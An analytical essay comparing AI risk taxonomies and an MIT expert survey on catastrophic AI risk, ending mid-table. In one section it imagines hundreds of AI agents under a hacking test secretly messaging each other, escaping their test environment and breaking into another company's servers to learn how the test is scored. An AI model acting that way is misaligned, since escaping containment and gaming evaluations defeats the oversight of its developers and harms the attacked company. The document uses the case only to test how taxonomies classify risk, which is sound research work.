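Volunteers who work with the AIAAIC Repository, a public collection of more than 1,500 AI incidents and controversies, wanted a taxonomy that ordinary people could use. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) argue that most earlier schemes were written for officials and specialists, leaving the public unable to recognise or report harm. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* divides 69 specific harms into nine types: autonomy, physical, psychological, reputational, financial and business, human rights and civil liberties, societal and cultural, political and economic, and environmental.

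The child's poisoning would count as a physical harm, under "personal health deterioration". If the same chatbot poisoned enough children, a coder could add "damage to public health", which is in the societal and cultural type. The number of victims therefore affects the coding, even though the scheme has no severity scale.

The group drafted its categories from earlier taxonomies and human rights charters, asked outside experts to comment, and then tried the scheme on real cases. In nine rounds between February and April 2024, members made more than 1,000 annotations on 39 incidents. They measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 means perfect agreement, and discussed and revised the definitions where they disagreed. The MIT database lacks this kind of check. The check's main weakness is that the testers had helped to write the definitions, and people who have spent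 months arguing about a category tend to apply it alike. Abercrombie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the group had tested the scheme, so they have yet to show that it is clear to the general public.

Annotators can record as many harms as they find in an incident and must mark each one as actual or potential. A harm is actual if the reports explicitly state that it occurred, and potential if they suggest that it is reasonably likely. Weidinger and colleagues applied similar labels to whole types of risk in 2021. Labelling each incident separately is better, because a type of harm that is common in general may not have occurred in a particular incident.

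*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, a 2025 preprint by Li and colleagues described in the MIT AI Risk Repository, sorts 499 publicly reported incidents by the type of harm, how it came about and who experienced it.

Incidents show more convincingly than argument that a harm is possible, but they are a poor guide to how common it is. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that many incident databases depend on voluntary reports, so they may contain the events that attracted the most attention instead of the most probable or severe ones. The volunteers deliberately limited themselves to near-term and documented harms. Their nine headings could still classify an unprecedented disaster, since it too would injure people or destroy their livelihoods, but a record of past cases is unlikely to show how it would happen.

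### What theory predicts

For risks without a track record, researchers have to reason about how AI systems would behave. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) did this for groups of AI agents, which are systems that act with some independence and respond to one another. They distinguish three ways a group can fail, based on the agents' goals and what people want from them.

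| What the agents want | What people want | What goes wrong | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same thing | Cooperation | The agents fail to cooperate | Miscoordination |
| Different things | Cooperation | The agents fail to cooperate | Conflict |
| Either | No cooperation, as between competitors in a market | The agents cooperate | Collusion |

The driving models that blocked emergency vehicles are a case of miscoordination because they shared the goal of clearing a path but had learned different national conventions.

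Hammond and colleagues add seven risk factors that can lead to any of these failures. Three concern individual agents, which may lack information that others have, be unable to make believable promises, or have acquired bad habits from competitive training. Three others concern the group. A small change can spread through a network, agents that adapt to each other can set off feedback loops, and harmless parts can together form something with new goals or abilities. The seventh is security, since groups of agents create new ways to attack and be attacked. The factors may overlap, and the team does not claim the list is complete.

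This approach can cover systems that barely exist. In February 2025, the team wrote that groups of advanced agents were still rare or confined to controlled settings such as automated warehouses, but it identified problems that tests of a single model would miss. For example, two companies' agents may each do exactly what their owner wants and still end up in a damaging conflict because the owners' interests clash. The team supports its categories with real cases and some experiments of its own, but says that new methods will be needed to find out how likely and severe these risks are.

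According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes each risk by seven attributes: intent, competency, entity, polarity, linearity, reach and order. It applies them to six risks, including sudden loss of control and gradual loss of control. Separating these two seems sensible, because an abrupt takeover and a slow handover of decisions would require different warnings and defences. *Embodied AI* (2025), by Perlo and colleagues, divides the risks of AI systems that act in the physical world into informational, economic, social and physical risks.

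### Separating causes from harms

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) catalogues risk sources and measures that lower risk, to help people who write safety standards. A risk source is anything that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination with something else. The catalogue roughly follows the life of a model, from training data through testing and release to effects on society.

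One risk source, for example, is that a model may have seen the questions of a safety test during training, which makes its score unreliable. A corresponding measure is to put a unique string of characters into every test document, so that developers can find and remove those documents from the training data. Some measures create risks themselves. Techniques for examining the inside of a model can help researchers understand it, but also help an attacker find and weaken its safety features. The MIT database doesn't capture this kind of trade-off because it records only risks.

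Gipiškis and colleagues object that MIT's two taxonomies do not cleanly separate cause from effect. For example, they regard the domain "AI system safety, failures & limitations" as partly a set of causes. The objection is reasonable, because the domains cover both hazards that have not yet hurt anyone, such as a model that nobody can interpret, and actual harms, such as a wrongly refused loan. Slattery and colleagues meant the Domain Taxonomy to cover both, so the mixture is partly deliberate, but it makes the domains hard to compare.

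In an appendix, Gipiškis and colleagues propose one taxonomy for harms and a separate set of dimensions for risk sources. Some of the dimensions resemble MIT's causal codes and usefully extend them. The entity can be "a combination of humans and AI", and intent can be partial. An MIT coder would have to choose "other" in these cases. Another dimension separates isolated failures, in which one part breaks, from system failures, in which every part works as intended but their interaction causes harm. Their example of a system failure is the 2010 flash crash, which Critch and Russell had classified by its lack of an accountable party.

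The separation is still incomplete, because the proposed list of harms includes cyberattacks, manipulation and autonomous weapons, which are all ways of causing harm. The team concludes that there is no obvious best way to organise such a list, and that completeness matters more than organisation.

### The schemes compared

| Scheme | Starting material | Sorting rule | Size | Intended use | Severity, scale or reversibility |
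|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Domain Taxonomy | Published frameworks | Type of hazard or harm | 7 domains, 24 subdomains | Common reference | Not used |
| Zeng and colleagues | Government and company policies | Type of prohibited use or content | 314 categories on the lowest of 4 levels | Comparing policies, testing models | Not used |
| Uuk and colleagues | Academic papers | Area of society affected, with exceptions | 13 categories, 50 sources | Regulating systemic risk | Large scale required; "irreversible change" is one category |
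| Abercrombie and colleagues | Incidents, earlier taxonomies, rights charters | What the victim loses | 9 types, 69 specific harms | Public reporting, education, advocacy | No rating, but some harms to individuals and to the public are separate |
| Gipiškis and colleagues | Technical and policy literature | Mainly stage in a model's life | 7 chapters of sources and measures | Writing standards | Left to the user |
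| Hammond and colleagues | Theory, cases and experiments | Agents' goals and the intended behaviour | 3 failure modes, 7 risk factors | Research on groups of agents | Not used |

None of these schemes ranks risks by severity. Uuk and colleagues come closest to using reversibility, but they make it a separate category. A coder who wants to mark a cyberattack or an environmental disaster as permanent has to move it out of the category where readers would look for it.

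### A test case: an imagined break-in by AI agents

In a hypothetical case, an AI developer tests the hacking abilities of several hundred agents and tries to keep them isolated from one another. The agents find a way to exchange messages, get out of the test environment and together break into another company's servers to learn how the test is scored.

The MIT database codes statements in documents. If a framework included a warning about exactly this kind of event, the causal codes would be fairly easy to assign. The entity would be AI, and the intent would be "intentional" because the agents pursued a goal, whatever the developer intended. The timing would be "pre-deployment" if the warning concerned a model that no end user had yet received. That label is slightly odd for an attack that reaches another company, but it follows from the definition.

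The domain is much harder, because at least five subdomains have a claim.

| MIT subdomain | Reason to choose it | Reason to hesitate |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks | The agents got past the barriers around them | It describes the weakness and leaves out who exploited it |
| 4.2 Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm | The event was a cyberattack | The subdomain is about people who use AI to attack |
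| 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals | The agents acted against their designers' aims | It leaves out the coordination between them |
| 7.2 AI possessing dangerous capabilities | The attack required hacking skills | The testers already wanted to measure those skills |
| 7.6 Multi-agent risks | Hundreds of agents worked together | It leaves out why they attacked |

Under the MIT AI Risk Repository's one-category rule, subdomains 7.1 and 7.6 seem the strongest candidates, and the choice would depend on whether the source emphasised the agents' aims or their cooperation. Five documents describing the same danger could therefore end up in five different subdomains.

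In AIR 2024, the break-in fits clearly under both security risks, which include breaches of confidentiality, and the autonomous unsafe operation of systems. Both come under the same top-level heading, so a reader who starts there would find either. But the company policies behind the taxonomy mostly restrict what customers may do, so they would not have prevented this attack, which happened during the developer's own test.

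The multi-agent scheme fits better. The failure mode is collusion, in a slightly extended sense, because the agents cooperated where the testers wanted them isolated. The risk factor of multi-agent security also applies, and Hammond and colleagues list "swarm attacks" as an example of it. Emergent agency applies too if the group could do something that its members could not. The factors may overlap, so there is no need to choose between them. The scheme is much less useful for recording what the attacked company lost or whose barriers failed.

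MIT's rule doesn't capture the combination of factors that the break-in required, which were hacking skill, an unapproved aim, a channel for messages and barriers that didn't hold. Each calls for a different remedy, and a developer who looked up the event under 7.6 alone might improve the monitoring of messages and leave the barriers as they were. The obvious solution is to keep one main code for counting and allow additional codes for searching. This would make coding slower, and coders would have to agree on when an additional code is justified. The AIAAIC volunteers already let their annotators record several harms for one incident, so the approach is workable.

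### One shared taxonomy or several?

The best argument for a single taxonomy is that it would make reports of harm comparable. Abercrombie and colleagues note that the AIAAIC Repository and the AI Incident Database define harms differently, which makes their outputs inconsistent. Nobody can add up two sets of figures, or compare one country's with another's, if the categories differ. Zeng and colleagues make a similar case for companies that operate under several legal systems and have to work out whether differently worded rules forbid the same thing. A shared list can also help people in different organisations notice risks they would have missed alone.

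The schemes differ largely because they serve different users. Someone testing a chatbot can use hundreds of narrow prohibitions, but a parent reporting a poisoned child needs a short list in plain language, and an engineer needs to know which measure addresses which source of risk. A taxonomy meant for all of them would probably be too long for the parent and too vague for the engineer. A single list would also lead everyone to overlook the same risks. If AIR 2024 had been the only taxonomy in use, for example, its readers would have had little reason to think about collusion between agents. Ziosi and colleagues repeat Koessler and Schuett's (2023) warning that taxonomies can seem misleadingly complete when there is little empirical data behind them.

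It would also be hard to judge fairly which taxonomy is best. Abercrombie and colleagues compare their scheme with eight others by checking which of their own nine types of harm each one addresses. Theirs addresses all nine, and *TASRA*, by Critch and Russell, addresses four. But *TASRA* sorts risks by accountability, and a comparison based on its questions would have produced a very different result. The MIT team's coverage figures have the same weakness.

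On balance, the case for having several taxonomies is stronger, provided that someone publishes how their categories correspond. Incident reporting is the exception, because the purpose of collecting reports is to count and compare them. Some taxonomies already borrow from others. Gipiškis and colleagues, for instance, took most of their categories of direct harm from AIR 2024 and a US government document. The MIT database goes further, because users can look up how the original categories of each framework in its collection map onto MIT's.

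## Does the number of entries show how much weight a risk gets?

The number of entries for a risk in the MIT AI Risk Repository depends largely on how finely authors divide the subject, so it is a poor measure of how much attention they give the risk and does not measure how much harm to expect. In the 2026 version, toxic content, such as hate speech and pornography, makes up 8% of the entries, while cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm make up 5%. But only 33% of the documents mention toxic content, and 60% mention cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm.

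### Entries and documents compared

Slattery and colleagues give both percentages for every subdomain. The last column below is a rough estimate of how many entries a document contributes if it covers the subdomain. The estimate assumes that the percentages are out of the 1,506 entries with a domain code and the 72 documents with codable risks.

| Subdomain | Share of entries | Share of documents | Entries per document |
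|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 6% | 63% | 2 |
| 1.2 Exposure to toxic content | 8% | 33% | 5 |
| 1.3 Unequal performance across groups | 1% | 16% | 1 |
| 2.1 Compromise of privacy | 5% | 56% | 2 |
| 2.2 AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks | 7% | 34% | 4 |
| 3.1 False or misleading information | 3% | 37% | 2 |
| 3.2 Pollution of information ecosystem | 1% | 16% | 1 |
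| 4.1 Disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale | 6% | 51% | 2 |
| 4.2 Cyberattacks, weapons, and mass harm | 5% | 60% | 2 |
| 4.3 Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation | 5% | 37% | 3 |
| 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use | 4% | 33% | 3 |
| 5.2 Loss of human agency and autonomy | 3% | 34% | 2 |
| 6.1 Power centralization | 4% | 41% | 2 |
| 6.2 Increased inequality and decline in employment quality | 4% | 44% | 2 |
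| 6.3 Devaluation of human effort | 2% | 32% | 1 |
| 6.4 Competitive dynamics | 1% | 21% | 1 |
| 6.5 Governance failure | 4% | 27% | 3 |
| 6.6 Environmental harm | 4% | 38% | 2 |
| 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals | 7% | 49% | 3 |
| 7.2 AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 5% | 26% | 4 |
| 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | 8% | 56% | 3 |
| 7.4 Lack of transparency or interpretability | 3% | 30% | 2 |
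| 7.5 AI welfare and rights | Under 1% | 3% | 1 to 2 |
| 7.6 Multi-agent risks | 3% | 7% | 9 |

The published percentages are rounded to whole numbers, so a share of 1% could mean 8 to 22 entries. This makes the estimates least reliable for the smallest subdomains.

In 20 of the 24 subdomains, each document contributes between one and three entries on average. Toxic content is one of the exceptions, with about 120 entries from 24 documents, or about five each. The subdomain covering cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm has about 75 entries from 43 documents, or fewer than two each.

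This difference probably reflects what the lists are for. A company that tests chatbots has good reason to list hate speech, sexual material and encouragement of violence separately, because each needs different test questions. Someone warning about weapons may cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones in a single paragraph, which becomes one entry. The company's list then produces three times as many entries as the warning, even if both authors consider the weapons far more dangerous.

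Multi-agent risks are the extreme case, with about 45 entries from only five documents. Most of the 45 probably come from the report by Hammond and colleagues, which has entries in no other subdomain. False or misleading information has the same share of entries, but about five times as many documents mention it.

The pattern also affects whole domains. "AI system safety, failures and limitations" has 26% of the entries, nearly twice the share of "discrimination and toxicity" (14%). The shares of documents that cover each domain are much closer, at 78% and 70%.

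Slattery and colleagues sometimes treat the number of entries as a sign of attention. They note that 62% of entries describe risks that arise after deployment and only 13% describe earlier ones, and warn that too much focus on deployed systems could hide dangers from development. They add that the right balance would depend on evidence about frequency and severity, which they did not review. The imbalance is nearly five to one by entries but only three to two by documents, since 69 documents contain at least one risk from after deployment and 46 contain at least one from before it. Authors seem to write less about development, but most still cover it.

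### Why the share of documents is better but still imperfect

The share of documents that mention a risk is a better guide to how widely authors recognise it than the number of entries, because the share does not depend on how finely each author divides the subject. But a passing sentence counts as much as a whole report, and a taxonomy published in several versions counts several times.

The number of entries also depends on the rules for including documents. Slattery and colleagues call for more attention to AI welfare, noting that only two documents discuss it. The causal codes for this subdomain are all split into thirds, which suggests that it has only three entries. But the team normally excludes documents about a single category of risk, such as the 2024 report on AI welfare by Long and colleagues that the article cites. The low count therefore shows that general lists of AI risks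 rarely include AI welfare, but it doesn't measure how much work specialists have done on the subject.

One could also weight the documents by how often they are cited. Slattery and colleagues list the 20 most cited documents, using Google Scholar counts from November 2025. The three taxonomies by Weidinger and colleagues have 1,913 of the 6,123 citations on that list, or 31%. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* has 225. Weighting by citations would therefore give more weight to the language model harms that Weidinger and colleagues described. But older papers have had more time to be cited, and people cite papers for many reasons. The second most cited document, with 933 citations, is a general article on the uses and challenges of ChatGPT, and many who cite it probably have no interest in its list of risks.

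### How the choice of documents changes the figures

Comparing the 2024 version with the current one shows how much the results depend on the sample.

| Subdomain | Entries, 2024 | Entries, 2026 | Documents, 2024 | Documents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 8% | 6% | 63% | 63% |
| Exposure to toxic content | 6% | 8% | 34% | 33% |
| False or misleading information | 5% | 3% | 39% | 37% |
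| Cyberattacks, weapons, and mass harm | 5% | 5% | 54% | 60% |
| Competitive dynamics | 1% | 1% | 12% | 21% |
| Environmental harm | 2% | 4% | 32% | 38% |

In 2024, discrimination accounted for 8% of entries and toxic content for 6%. Toxic content now leads by the same margin, although the share of documents that mention each has hardly changed. This is probably because the newer documents divide toxic content more finely. In the first version, 14 documents supplied roughly 47 entries on it, or about three each. Ten later documents supplied roughly 70 more, or about seven each.

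By contrast, the share of documents that mention competitive dynamics, such as races between companies, rose from 12% to 21%, but the subject still makes up only 1% of the entries. Its share of entries stays small because documents usually treat it as a single point.

The causal codes also shifted. The share of entries coded as caused by AI fell from 51% to 42%, and the share coded as caused by humans rose from 34% to 38%. If the team did not change its older codes, humans are the more common cause in the newer entries, at about four in ten compared with about a third for AI.

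### Adding up the catastrophic risks

The MIT taxonomies have no category for catastrophic risk and no code for severity. To find out how much of the database concerns catastrophe, a user has to choose some subdomains and add up their shares, and the total depends heavily on which ones they include.

| Set | Subdomains | Share of entries |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 4.2 Cyberattacks, weapons, and mass harm; 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals; 7.2 AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 17% |
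| Wide | The narrow set, plus 6.1 Power centralization; 6.4 Competitive dynamics; 6.5 Governance failure; 7.6 Multi-agent risks | 29% |
| Wider still | The wide set, plus 4.1 Disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale; 5.2 Loss of human agency and autonomy; 6.6 Environmental harm; 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | 50% |

The narrow set contains the subdomains whose definitions refer most directly to mass harm or to AI systems escaping control. The wide set adds subdomains about conditions that could make a catastrophe more likely or harder to stop.

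The last set's additional subdomains come from documents explicitly about very large-scale harm. Critch and Russell's *TASRA*, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* and Chin's 2025 paper on catastrophic risks together have entries in nine subdomains, including four that the wide set leaves out. For example, Chin's paper has entries under environmental harm and loss of human agency, and *TASRA* has some under lack of capability or robustness.

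None of these totals is the share of entries about catastrophic risk, because every set includes minor harms. Subdomain 4.2 covers malware, which may shut down a national power grid or the computers at one dental office. The description of governance failure includes gaps in copyright law, and lack of capability or robustness would cover a chatbot that cannot do arithmetic.

The narrow and wide sets also leave out some of the worst outcomes. Slattery and colleagues give a "lab leak", an example they take from Critch and Russell, as one possible result of poor safeguards in their description of subdomain 7.3. The description of power centralization, which is missing from the narrow set, includes a totalitarian regime that might be extremely difficult to remove.

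Reading all 1,725 entries and marking the catastrophic ones would solve the problem of boundaries, but the count would still only show how often authors describe catastrophes, not how likely they are. Fifty entries about engineered pandemics might all repeat one argument. The MIT team turned to a separate survey of experts for judgements about likelihood and severity.

### Do equal rows make extreme risks look ordinary?

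In the database, a student's plagiarised essay and an engineered pandemic each get one row. People who worry most about extreme risks can object that this format hides the most important difference between them. A pandemic could kill millions of people, so even a small chance of one may deserve more effort than near-certain plagiarism. One expert who reviewed the draft Causal Taxonomy asked for ratings of both severity and probability.

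Some readers look for a ranking of the risks. In a forum discussion of Boing Boing's *MIT's AI risk database exposes 700+ ways AI could ruin your life*, commenters argued about whether to judge the risks by severity or likelihood. One claimed that the MIT study was concerned with likelihood, but the database rates neither.

Slattery and colleagues answered the general objection in the 2025 edition of their paper. They described the repository as a catalogue and said it isn't an argument about which risks matter more. They don't expect it to settle disagreements about priorities, but they hope shared terms will resolve disputes that are only about words, so that people can argue about the real ones.

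This is a fair defence of the database, but it fits poorly with some of the team's advice on using it. In the 2026 article, Slattery and colleagues suggest that organisations use the 24 subdomains as a checklist when they review a product's design, and show due diligence by documenting how they address each relevant one. They also recommend using the taxonomies to guide resource allocation. A developer of a powerful biology model that dealt with every subdomain except 4.2 could truthfully report that it had covered 23 out of 24 without having done anything about bioweapons. The word "relevant" offers some protection, but the developer decides what is relevant. A checklist can help a company find risks it has overlooked, but the company also needs information on severity to decide how to allocate resources.

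Adding a severity rating to each entry would be hard because many entries are too vague to rate, such as a statement that AI may be biased against some groups. Others describe something that isn't yet a harm, such as a poorly trained model, which could be harmless or disastrous depending on whether it recommends films or controls a reactor. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the database does not separate these "instrumental" risks from "terminal" ones, in which AI causes harm. Incidents are easier to rate because they have already happened, and the MIT AI Risk Repository's separate collection of incidents can be filtered by severity of harm and number of people affected.

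A more modest option would be to record the largest harm each source claims, with values such as "individuals", "a whole society", "human extinction" and "not stated". This would follow the team's existing rule of coding risks as their sources present them, and the team wouldn't have to decide whether the claims are true. Users could find every entry about extinction without guessing which subdomains to search. They would still need other evidence to decide how seriously to take that risk.

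### Does the list lend standing to speculative risks?

The opposite complaint is that speculative risks gain credibility from being listed beside harms that have already happened. Unfair discrimination and AI welfare are both defined, numbered subdomains in the same table, although people are already being wrongly refused loans and nobody knows whether an AI system could suffer. An official new to the subject might reasonably assume that the evidence for the two is similar.

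A commenter in the same Boing Boing discussion made a political version of this argument. The commenter wrote that the businesspeople who fund AI don't care about racial bias or privacy violations, and so are glad when the public worries instead about thought experiments like Roko's Basilisk, an imagined future AI that punishes people who did not help to create it. A forum comment is weak evidence about anyone's motives, and this one criticized the industry more than the database. But it explains why the order and format of a list can matter to people already harmed by AI, since attention to imagined dangers leaves less for real ones if public attention is limited.

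Weidinger and colleagues labeled risks as "observed" or "anticipated", but the MIT team did not carry those labels over into its Domain Taxonomy. Users can filter the database by whether a risk arises before or after deployment, but not by whether it has ever occurred.

Slattery and colleagues reply that readers shouldn't take a risk's inclusion as an endorsement of its importance or of how a source describes it. There is also little sign that speculative risks have crowded out familiar ones, at least in the documents they collected. Unfair discrimination is the most frequently mentioned subdomain, appearing in 63% of documents, compared with 56% for privacy and 3% for AI welfare. But these figures don't measure what officials or journalists pay attention to, which is the critics' main concern.

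There is also a good reason to include risks that few people discuss. Taniel Yusef, a University of Cambridge researcher who was not involved in the project, told MIT CSAIL that studies of military uses of AI, such as systems that support decisions in war, are hard to find, and that without them it can be difficult to explain technical risks to non-experts. A database limited to well-documented harms would be least useful for subjects like these, where evidence is scattered or secret.

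The critics have a stronger case when the team goes beyond listing risks and recommends that others cover them. Slattery and colleagues want new frameworks to include more of the risks in the repository, and they single out AI welfare and multi-agent risks as neglected. If authors follow this advice, more documents will mention AI welfare, and the team will count those documents in a later version. The share of documents that mention it would then rise even if nobody had learned anything new about whether AI systems can suffer. Anyone who treats the rise as a sign of growing concern would partly be measuring the repository's influence.

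The complaint that extreme risks look ordinary seems more serious than the one about speculative risks, because organisations that follow the team's advice would use the subdomains as a checklist. The complaint about speculative risks would be easier to fix. The team could restore the labels "observed" and "anticipated", and add a date and a link to a documented case for each observed risk. Someone would have to keep the labels up to date, since an anticipated risk can suddenly become an observed one.

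## Which risks do experts judge most likely to be catastrophic?

The experts MIT surveyed in late 2025 judged AI systems with dangerous capabilities most likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, giving this a 21.5% chance on average. They gave a 21.0% chance to a catastrophe from people using AI for weapons and cyberattacks, and 18.0% to one from the concentration of power. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri et al., June 2026) reports these figures. A loss of $100 billion is enough to count as a catastrophe in the survey, so the figures are not estimates of the chance of mass death.

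### How the survey worked

Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries. To qualify, people needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The team emailed people from its own database, asked participants to nominate colleagues, approached professional networks and posted a public form for self-nominations. Of the 826 people it invited from the database or through colleagues, 163 (20%) completed the survey. If all of them are among the 272, the other 109 came through networks or the public form.

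The Delphi study had three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts (79%) completed all of them. Experts could revise their ratings between rounds. They rated only the subdomains in which they claimed expertise, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

Each expert divided 100 points among five severity levels, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each was over the next five years. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations continue their existing practices and add no measures specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

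The published 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is the average number of points, out of 100, that experts put on "catastrophic". For example, an expert who puts 10 points on "minor", 40 on "substantial", 40 on "severe" and 10 on "catastrophic" is giving catastrophe a 10% chance. The levels are numbered from 1 to 5, so this expert's mean severity is 3.5. MIT's *Severity Rankings*, a web page for exploring the data, describes its bars as the percentage who "chose Catastrophic", which is misleading because experts could split their points between levels.

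Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the work and reviewed the design. The team says the bank did not influence the data, analysis or reporting. Two of the bank's employees are among the paper's 188 authors, many of whom served on the panel. The authors also include Gipiškis, Chin and Ziosi, whose work on AI risks was mentioned earlier, so the survey is not fully independent of the literature the MIT taxonomy summarises.

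### The five highest-rated risks

The team ranked the risks by mean severity under business as usual. The table gives the top five, reordered by the chance of catastrophe.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations | Mean severity | Experts in this area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% | 3.49 | 120 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% | 3.49 | 84 |
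| Power centralization | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% | 3.47 | 80 |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% | 3.49 | 68 |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% | 3.44 | 71 |

The mean severities of the top five risks are almost identical, with only 0.05 between first and fifth place. That gap would disappear if experts on average moved five of their 100 points on false information up by one level, so the order within the top five means very little. The paper's executive summary leaves competitive dynamics out of its list of the most severe risks, although that risk ties for first place.

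Mean severity also hides differences in the chance of catastrophe. An expert who spreads points as 10, 20, 15, 20 and 35 across the five levels has a mean severity of 3.5, the same as the expert in the earlier example, but puts the chance of catastrophe at 35% instead of 10%. A difference like this probably explains why false information is in the top five by mean severity. The paper puts the chance of catastrophe under business as usual at about 17% for AI misalignment, in which systems pursue goals that conflict with those of people, and 12.8% for false information, but misalignment isn't in the top five. MIT Sloan, the university's business school, described the five as "the most likely to produce the most severe harms", which is wrong for false information if "most severe" means catastrophic.

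Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks reached at least 10%. The team treats 10% as a convenient reference level and warns that small changes to the severity scale could push individual risks above or below it. The interval for false information extends below 10%, and the intervals for other risks near 10% may too.

The experts did not estimate the combined chance of at least one catastrophe. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined chance would be about 85%. But the surveyed risks are not independent. For example, a race between developers could lead to the release of a dangerous model, which someone could then use in a cyberattack. If nearly all the catastrophes involved dangerous capabilities, the combined chance could be little more than the 21.5% for that risk alone. The survey cannot narrow this range, and the team warns against reading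 the 18 figures to mean that a catastrophe is highly likely.

### Severity, concern and number of entries

The team also asked all 272 experts to choose up to three risks that concerned them most, whatever their field. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%, followed by power centralization (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and dangerous capabilities and loss of consensus reality (21.6% each). If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have received 12.5%. The leading concern got only about twice that, so the experts did not strongly agree on priorities.

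Some risks rank very differently by concern and by severity. Overreliance on AI, for example, is eighth by concern but only 20th by severity. The team suggests that experts may find risks outside their own field more striking, or may care about harms that the severity scale does not capture well. Both explanations seem plausible. One expert described overreliance as a silent, self-reinforcing loss of judgement in health care, education and government. Such a loss is hard to count in deaths or dollars.

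Weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization, and dangerous capabilities are in the top five on both measures, and all three stay above 10% with mitigations. This is the most dependable part of the ranking, because everyone was asked the question about concerns, so the answers did not depend on which experts rated which risk. Few earlier surveys compared AI risks with one another, according to the team, so there is little outside evidence for checking the rest of the ranking.

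The experts' ranking also differs from a ranking by number of entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository. Competitive dynamics ties for the highest mean severity but has about 1% of the entries, while toxic content has about 8% and didn't make the top five for either severity or concern.

### What the experts expect from mitigations

With pragmatic mitigations, mean severity fell for every risk, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points. Experts still gave five risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe: 12% each for dangerous capabilities, for weapons and cyberattacks, and for environmental harm, and 11% each for power centralization and for inequality and unemployment. Only 34 experts claimed expertise in environmental harm, the fewest for any risk, so its high ranking is less certain than the others.

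The chance of catastrophe fell most for risks that started high. The team notes that this may be because mitigations work better on them, because some are already under way, or because a high number has further to fall. The last explanation cannot fully explain the pattern, since the chance for competitive dynamics started below that for power centralization but fell by ten percentage points rather than seven.

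The experts' comments suggest a better explanation. One thought that developers could fairly easily make the race less intense, for example by forming a jointly owned insurance company and policing each other through it. Another, commenting on power centralization, argued that pragmatic mitigations target safety instead of competition and that antitrust action is slow. If these views are typical, the experts see the race as a coordination problem that companies have some interest in solving, but think that companies benefiting from concentrated power have little reason to give it up.

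The team kept the description of this scenario short to avoid steering the experts, and acknowledges that the experts may have pictured different policies when they rated it. In the comments, one expert assumed mandatory tests before release and controls on computing power. Another, writing about loss of human agency, assumed little more than labels showing where content came from, takedowns and screens that offer users a choice. A third objected to the words "cost-effective", arguing that nobody economises on safety in a nuclear plant. The 12% and 7% in the table are therefore not predictions of what any particular law would achieve.

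### Who is vulnerable, and who should act?

The experts also used a five-point scale to rate how vulnerable seven groups are to each risk and how responsible those groups are for addressing it. They considered AI users and other affected people highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks, but at most moderately responsible. They gave the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance actors, meaning governments, regulators and standards bodies. They rated companies that supply computing power and data as the least vulnerable. Among 14 sectors of the economy, they rated information, national security and finance as the most exposed.

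MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's public summary, calls this a "responsibility gap" and notes that the same division exists in aviation and medicine, where passengers and patients bear the danger while engineers, manufacturers and regulators are supposed to prevent it. But those industries have mandatory standards, enforcement and liability, which for AI are new or missing. The team argues that voluntary action is not enough, because a developer that slows down for safety bears the whole burden while everyone shares the benefit. This argument is sound, but it comes from economics and doesn't depend on the survey. The ratings show only that most of the panel would hold developers and governments responsible.

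Some experts disagreed. One compared AI to a knife and said that manufacturers would make only blunt knives if the law blamed them for stabbings. Another thought it was a mistake to hold regulators responsible for AI fraud, since a judge isn't responsible for crime in the way a criminal is. This expert saw the regulator's job as making someone else deal with the risk. The team had defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, ability and causal influence but asked for a single rating, so experts who agreed on all the facts could give different answers.

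The experts agreed more often on extreme ratings than on moderate ones. They reached consensus in 81% of cases where the median rating was "extremely vulnerable", but in only 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable". Part of this difference comes from the definition of consensus, which required at least 90% of answers to be within one point of the median and more than 60% to match it exactly (the supplement gives 50%). When the median is the top score, at least half the answers must match it, but when the median is in the middle of the scale, fewer may match.

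### A million deaths or $100 billion

The table shows three of the ten kinds of harm on the severity scale. The other seven are toxic content, unequal treatment, violations of rights, loss of privacy, and damage to infrastructure, property and the environment.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
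| 2 Minor | Serious injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
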